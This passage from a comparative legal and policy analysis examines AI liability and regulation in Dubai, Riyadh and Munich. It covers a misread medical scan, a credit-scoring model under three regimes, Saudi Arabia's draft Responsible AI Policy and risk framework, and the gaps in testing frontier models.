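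If the doctor is liable and works under the clinic's direction, Article 266 makes the clinic liable too. If the doctor did nothing wrong, Article 266 does not apply, because the software is not an employee. The patient would then have to show that the clinic itself failed, perhaps by not checking the system after the update, or rely on the custodian rule. The clinic would reply that it could not have prevented an error in someone else's code.

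Consumer law could make the supplier liable without proof of negligence. But because the clinic bought the system, it is uncertain whether a court would let a patient claim as a consumer.

The developer made the mistake, but it may be the hardest defendant to hold liable. Article 247 attributes harm to the direct actor when a direct actor and an indirect cause combine to produce it, and a court might decide that the direct actor was the doctor. Article 20 applies the law of the country where the event behind the claim occurred. That could be Canadian law, because the developer released the update in Canada, or UAE law, because the system misread the scan in Dubai. The test records and the assets from which the developer would pay are probably in Canada.

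Even after a partial win, the patient could be left without full compensation. Under Article 253, each responsible party pays in proportion to its share of the blame unless the court makes them jointly liable. If the court put 70% of the blame on the developer and did not order joint liability, the patient could collect only 30% of the damages in Dubai.

#### In Riyadh

If the clinic were in Riyadh, the patient would need to prove that someone was at fault, which would be difficult if both the doctor and the clinic took reasonable care. If she succeeded, the presumption of causation would require the defendant to show that its error did not cause her harm. Article 129 makes a clinic liable for the fault of a doctor it has authority to supervise and direct.

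If an injured person can't show fault, their best argument is Article 132, the Saudi rule on custodians of things that need special care. *Civil Liability for Damages Caused by Autonomous Decisions of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comparison of Saudi, French and EU law, calls this the most viable traditional basis for such claims, but says it is difficult to identify the custodian of an autonomous system. O'Kane, in *Saudi Arabia's New Tort Law*, warns that Article 132 appears to impose strict liability but leaves the custodian "a substantial defense".

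In Saudi Arabia, the patient may be better off than in Dubai if several defendants are liable. Article 127 makes them jointly and severally liable, which would normally let her collect the full amount from the clinic. O'Kane reads the article more narrowly because it also requires the judge to fix each defendant's share. Article 142 leaves the amount of compensation for bodily harm to Sharia rules.

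#### In Munich

The EU AI Act, where comparisons with Europe often start, gives this patient no right to damages. Abouhaiba and colleagues also cite the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 to ease the burden of proof for people harmed by AI. It never became law, and Al Tamimi & Company reports that the Commission has withdrawn it.

The most relevant EU law is the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which expressly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it would not cover a system that a Munich clinic was already using in July. The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product.

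If the clinic installed a newly marketed system in 2027, the patient's claim would be quite different from the one in Dubai. She would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. She could sue the company that imported the system into the EU as well as the Canadian developer. The developer would remain responsible for defects introduced by its own updates, so she would not need to work out who had custody of the software. If technical complexity made the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume it, provided she showed it was likely. Her claims against the doctor and the clinic would still depend on German law.

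### What courts could fix, and what needs legislation

Gulf courts could interpret their existing codes to cover much of the harm AI causes. They could hold that software is a "thing", that a programming error does not excuse the operator, and that failing to test a system after an update is fault. UAE courts could also hold defendants jointly liable when one defendant is out of reach. A Canadian tribunal has already rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a "separate entity" responsible for its own mistakes, as Al Tamimi & Company recounts, and it did so without any AI statute.

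But courts could decide against claimants. Abouhaiba and colleagues describe a case about false output in which the Hangzhou Internet Court in China classed AI-generated content as a service, not a product. Users there must prove that the developer was at fault. The court reasoned that strict liability could hold back innovation, and a Gulf judge might find that convincing.

Some of the gaps need legislation. A court cannot create a guarantee fund, and it would struggle to hold an importer strictly liable for a foreign developer's defect without an existing law to that effect. Abouhaiba and colleagues want a specific AI law or amendments to the general rules, with compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a duty to warn users about false output. The Saudi comparison proposes a six-part framework that includes insurance for high-risk systems, joint liability and a rebuttable presumption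 of causation. Saudi Arabia already has a general rule on joint liability in Article 127 and a general rebuttable presumption of causation in Article 121.

The UAE may not need a new statute to make insurance compulsory for specific risks or to set up guarantee funds, because federal insurance law already lets the Central Bank do both, according to Abdou. The patient in Dubai would gain most from a product liability law that clearly covered software and its updates, gave injured people someone in the country to sue, and eased the burden of proof. Such a law could apply to all products and would not have to copy the EU AI Act.

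Better liability rules would help less when a credit-scoring model wrongly rejects someone's loan application. The patient eventually learned that the scan had been misread, but the loan applicant may never find out that a model made the decision, let alone that it was wrong.

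## Do high-risk uses and frontier models need binding rules?

High-risk uses such as credit scoring need some binding rules, because a customer cannot hold a bank to guidance that has no legal force. Saudi Arabia has drafted rules that would apply across sectors, while the UAE relies mainly on the regulator of each sector. It is harder to say whether the Gulf needs rules for frontier models. Neither country has a binding rule on testing these models, and the lawyers and consultants who explain the new Saudi and Emirati texts to companies hardly mention the subject.

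### Saudi Arabia's draft Responsible AI Policy

SDAIA opened a public consultation on a draft Responsible AI Policy on 3 April 2026. The draft covers government bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in the kingdom, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation. SDAIA's call for comments, which Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Invites Public, Entities to Share Views on Responsible AI Policy Draft* carried, describes a "preventive approach". In practice that means sorting AI systems into four tiers:

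- **Critical:** nobody may release the system.
- **High:** nobody may release the system until SDAIA has accredited its safety reports and the results of its technical safety tests.
- **Limited** and **minimal:** Digital Policy Alert mentions no approval before release.

SDAIA would publish a register showing which systems fall into which tier. The policy would be much stricter if SDAIA put a hundred kinds of system in the high tier than if it put in ten.

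The Saudi draft's approval step is stricter than its European counterpart. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a credit-scoring or hiring system carries out its own conformity assessment, whereas the Saudi draft would make the developer wait for the regulator's approval. That would give the public an independent check, but it could also create a long queue at SDAIA.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026), private companies that develop, operate or deploy AI would have to register with SDAIA and renew their certificate every year. Organisations would also need an AI office that reports to SDAIA and an evaluator who reviews each system periodically. They would have to monitor their systems continuously and send SDAIA periodic safety reports on high-risk ones, including any incidents and how they fixed them. SDAIA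 would accredit impact assessments and respond to incident reports. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) also lists audits of high-risk systems and "AI ethics labelling", which would show how mature a company's compliance is.

The duty on developers to embed watermarks in all AI outputs looks badly drafted. Watermarks make sense for synthetic video, but the duty would also cover outputs such as credit scores, and it is hard to see how a developer could watermark a number. The EU's marking duty covers only synthetic audio, images, video and text.

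#### Status and penalties

The policy was still a draft in September. OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), a database entry dated 8 September, lists it as "Proposed or under development", and Digital Policy Alert shows SDAIA processing the comments. Digital Policy Alert and Access Partnership, a consultancy that wrote while the consultation was open, give its closing date as 3 May, but DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) says it ran until June. SDAIA may have extended the deadline, but 3 May is better supported.

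The OECD also classes the policy as binding, but the policy is still a draft, so this classification can only describe what SDAIA intends. According to the same entry, supporting regulations and standards are expected to make the policy more "enforceable" later. Compliance would become mandatory first for large companies and for organisations in high-risk sectors.

SDAIA could order the suspension of critical and high-risk systems and take "deterrent measures" against developers that do not comply. Digital Policy Alert mentions no fines. Fines might need a separate law, because Article 38 of the kingdom's Basic Law allows no punishment without a basis in Sharia or a statutory text. For a company that sells only one product, a suspension could still hurt more than a fine.

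CMS says that Saudi Arabia has published no draft of an AI-specific law. Either CMS wrote that before April or it does not count a regulator's policy as a law. The difference between a policy and a law matters to lawyers, but it matters little to a company that needs SDAIA's approval before it can sell a product.

### The National AI Risk Management Framework

SDAIA adopted a second text, the National AI Risk Management Framework, on 14 July 2026. It is guidance, and it already applies to public and private organisations in every sector. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks* sets out its four stages:

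1. Define the system's context and scope.
2. Identify and assess the risks.
3. Treat the risks.
4. Monitor the system and review the risks continuously.

The law firm Gowling WLG counts five stages because it separates identifying risks from assessing them. It also dates the framework to April, three months before the launch.

In the first stage, an organisation records what the system is for, what data goes in and where a person must check the output. It then looks for seven types of risk, including bias, privacy, misinformation, deliberate misuse and over-reliance on the system. To treat a risk, it can redesign or stop the system, add safeguards, shift some of the risk through contracts or insurance, or accept what remains.

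#### How the scoring works

The organisation rates each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for impact, then multiplies the two. Gowling WLG gives the scales:

| Rating | Likelihood in a year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: under 1% | Low |
| 2 | Unlikely: 1–10% | Medium |
| 3 | Likely: 10–50% | High |
| 4 | Near-certain: 50% or more | Catastrophic |

A score of 1 or 2 is low, 3 to 6 is medium, 8 to 12 is high, and 16 is catastrophic. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 20% chance that its credit-scoring model will treat some group of applicants unfairly this year, and rates the impact as high. The score is 3 × 3 = 9, a high risk. If better testing cuts the chance to 5%, the score falls to 2 × 3 = 6, a medium risk.

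This is a reasonable way for a bank to decide what to fix first, but it works badly for rare disasters. A threat to public safety with a 0.9% chance each year scores 1 × 4 = 4, which is medium. A trivial fault that is almost certain also scores 4. The first risk could be far worse than the second, but the likelihood rating rises only fourfold from a chance below 1% to one above 50%. A system reaches the top category only if it has at least an even chance of causing a catastrophe within a year.

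The formula also leaves out uncertainty about how a model will behave and scores only likelihood and severity. Gowling WLG reports that SDAIA's framework defines risk by all three. An organisation that doesn't know how likely a failure is must still pick a number, and a guess that is too low will make the system look safer than it is.

The framework's worked example is a fairly easy test of its method. In it, a government agency uses a large language model to draft internal reports from non-sensitive information, and a person reviews every draft. The assessment lists eight risks, all rated medium.

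### How advisers read the Saudi texts

Gowling WLG calls the framework a governance tool and says it sets no performance benchmarks or model-testing rules. The firm still expects the framework's accountability principles to influence "future enforcement and liability decisions". For instance, a court might treat a company's failure to assess an obvious risk as evidence of fault, though the firm cites no case where this has happened.

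Access Partnership sees the draft policy as a move from broad principles to day-to-day requirements, but tells businesses that this does not amount to an AI law. It advises them to bring their privacy, security, product and compliance teams together and to comment before SDAIA finalizes the text.

DGA Group, which advises companies and governments on policy, makes the boldest forecast. It describes the risk framework as non-binding but expects binding instruments to follow such texts "in time". The draft policy supports that forecast, since it would make risk classification a condition of release. DGA Group sells help with such changes, so it has some reason to present them as likely. It also describes pressure in the other direction from SDAIA's draft AI-First Policy, which would make AI the default option that government bodies consider for their services.

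Like most law firms in the region, the three tell clients what regulation is probably coming and how to prepare for it. None of them argues that Saudi Arabia should have binding rules.

### The UAE's sector route

The UAE has no equivalent to the Saudi draft. Its rules for high-risk uses come from regulators that already license the businesses involved, and these rules vary widely in how binding they are.

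Autonomous vehicles have the firmest rules. Dubai's Law No. 9 of 2023 requires a licence from the emirate's transport authority to operate one, and Ras Al Khaimah now has its own law. Abu Dhabi's health department has had an AI policy since 2018. It also licenses the emirate's clinics, so they have a practical reason to follow the policy even where the wording is general.

On 11 February 2026 the Central Bank of the UAE issued a guidance note on AI for the banks, insurers and other financial firms it licenses. Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* (2026) and the Emirati law firm Hadef & Partners (2026) both describe the note as non-binding. Hadef & Partners nevertheless expects the central bank to use it when supervising firms, and thinks regulators will probably check AI through their existing frameworks rather than set up a separate regime.

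Frederik Bisbjerg (2026), who runs a Dubai company that manages motor insurance claims, explains why the note may carry more weight than its label suggests. The note uses "should" instead of "shall" for what it expects of firms, but much of it repeats duties from binding instruments such as the central bank's Consumer Protection Regulation. A bank that misleads a borrower about an AI decision could therefore be breaking a binding rule as well as ignoring the note. Bisbjerg's company markets its own "auditable compliance" to insurers, so there is reason to treat the more urgent parts of this account with care.

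### One credit-scoring system under three sets of rules

A hypothetical bank builds its own model to score personal loan applicants. Under the EU AI Act, the system is high-risk because credit scoring is a listed use. The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk does not apply, because scoring borrowers involves profiling them. The system would probably be high-risk under the Saudi draft too, but that would depend on SDAIA's register. The UAE note has no such tiers. It uses "high-impact decision" to mean one that materially affects a customer's access to financial products, and gives a loan application as an example.

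| | EU AI Act | Saudi draft policy | UAE central bank note |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Binding from 2 December 2027 | None while it is a draft | Non-binding |
| **Before launch** | Manage risks, control data quality, document the system, complete a conformity assessment, assess the effect on fundamental rights | Register with SDAIA, submit safety reports and test results, wait for accreditation | Test for bias, enter the model in an inventory, make the board accountable for it |
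| **In use** | Keep logs, assign competent people to oversee it, report serious incidents | Monitor continuously, send periodic safety reports, document incidents | Test for bias every year and after major changes, keep the ability to switch the model off |
| **For the applicant** | Notice that the bank uses the system; an explanation on request | Features that make the model's decisions easier to interpret | Notice, an explanation, a way to challenge the decision and human review |

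The UAE note offers credit applicants the most protection on paper. Hadef & Partners says a fully automated credit decision with no possibility of human intervention is unlikely to satisfy the central bank. But if a Dubai bank refuses to explain a rejection, the applicant cannot sue on the note alone. Data protection law may not help either, because the UAE PDPL excludes banking and credit data that other legislation covers.

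The European applicant has a firmer right but will have to wait for it. Even after December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to a model that a private bank was already using, unless the bank significantly changes the model's design. A bank that launches its model in November 2027 and makes only minor changes to it could avoid those duties for years. EU data protection law already gives people some protection against fully automated decisions.

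The Saudi draft would do most to stop a bad model before launch but, judging by what Digital Policy Alert and Access Partnership report, least to help someone the model rejects. Registration and safety reports would go to SDAIA, so a rejected borrower in Riyadh would have to rely on SDAIA noticing the problem, or use the Saudi PDPL if the bank had mishandled personal data.

For credit, the UAE could get most of the benefit of a statute by making the note's annual bias test, explanation and human review mandatory. The central bank already has the supervisors to enforce them. This would not help someone whom a Dubai letting agent turns down after scoring their creditworthiness, because the central bank does not license letting agents. The EU AI Act would cover the same use in Europe.

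### Frontier models

A regulator can judge a credit-scoring system by its one purpose, but a general-purpose model can draft a letter or help someone look for weaknesses in a power company's network. Rules for particular uses apply to it only after someone has built it into a product.

State-backed bodies do most of the Gulf's work on large models. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, trains the Falcon models. G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence helped build Jais, an Arabic and English model. In Saudi Arabia, SDAIA began the Arabic model ALLaM. HUMAIN, a company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025, then took it over.

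Falcon 180B, from 2023, gives a sense of scale. It has 180 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb allows six computing operations per parameter per token:

6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴

That is just under 40% of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. A later Gulf model could easily pass the threshold, given the computing power both countries are buying.

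Hosting frontier models may matter sooner than training them. G42 is building the Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, and HUMAIN is building large data centres in Saudi Arabia. The machines at those sites will be under Gulf jurisdiction, whoever runs the strongest models on them.

#### What the domestic rules require

No binding rule in either country requires developers of frontier models to test them for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents or give outside evaluators access. The Saudi risk framework covers large language models, but only as guidance. Its scoring is weakest on the risks that people worry about most with frontier models, those that are unlikely in any one year but extremely harmful. The draft policy would require tests and safety reports for high-risk systems. It applies to "applications or solutions based on AI technologies", so it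 is unclear whether it would cover a model that nobody has yet built into an application.

The advisers say almost nothing for or against binding rules for frontier models. Gowling WLG mentions in passing that large models can show "unexpected new abilities". Access Partnership, DGA Group, Hadef & Partners and Pinsent Masons discuss AI as something that a company buys, builds into a service and has to account for. None of them asks who should check a model before its release, or what a Gulf government should do if a model hosted on its territory turned out to be dangerous. This is probably because their clients are mostly banks, suppliers and employers.

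#### The EU's duties

The EU AI Act is much more specific. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached or will reach the threshold. The Act's duties for models with systemic risk then apply, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model behave badly).

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet the Act's duties. Developers that sign it must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to send a first report within two days if their model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers that don't sign must show the Commission how else they meet the Act's duties.

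If an Abu Dhabi laboratory released a very large model in Europe, customers in the Gulf would benefit from the tests that the Act requires. The EU's duties would not apply if the laboratory offered the model only in the Gulf, and no domestic duties would replace them.

#### Guarding the chips and overseeing the model

The United States sets the firmest outside conditions on Gulf AI. Since 2023 it has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The US government's main concern is that China might obtain the chips or use them remotely.

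Such conditions can keep a data centre secure without making the models inside it safe. HUMAIN could keep its promises about the hardware by accounting for every chip, screening every customer and encrypting the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). An approved customer could still ask the model for help in attacking a hospital's network and get it. Only testing the model's behaviour before release, or monitoring its use afterwards, would have a chance of catching the problem.

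Security still matters, because a thief who copies a well-tested model can remove its safeguards. Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) took comments until 5 August 2026 on draft guidelines that cover generative AI and AI agents. NCA (2026) lists four domains: cybersecurity governance, defence, resilience and third-party security. DGA Group says the guidelines will not be binding.

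Guarding the weights serves no purpose for some Gulf models because the weights are public. The Technology Innovation Institute, for example, lets anyone download Falcon's weights and cannot recall them if someone later finds a dangerous use. Testing before release is the only safeguard the institute fully controls, and no law requires it to test.

A binding rule could start with that duty and apply it only above a high computing threshold, so that it would not affect a start-up adapting someone else's model. It could also require the operators of the largest data centres to report serious incidents. Choosing the evaluator would be difficult. In Saudi Arabia the obvious candidate is SDAIA, which began the country's best-known model, and in Abu Dhabi the government owns the institute that trains Falcon. The independent oversight that Ray and colleagues recommend for the UAE would matter even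 more here than in banking, because the central bank does not build the models it supervises.
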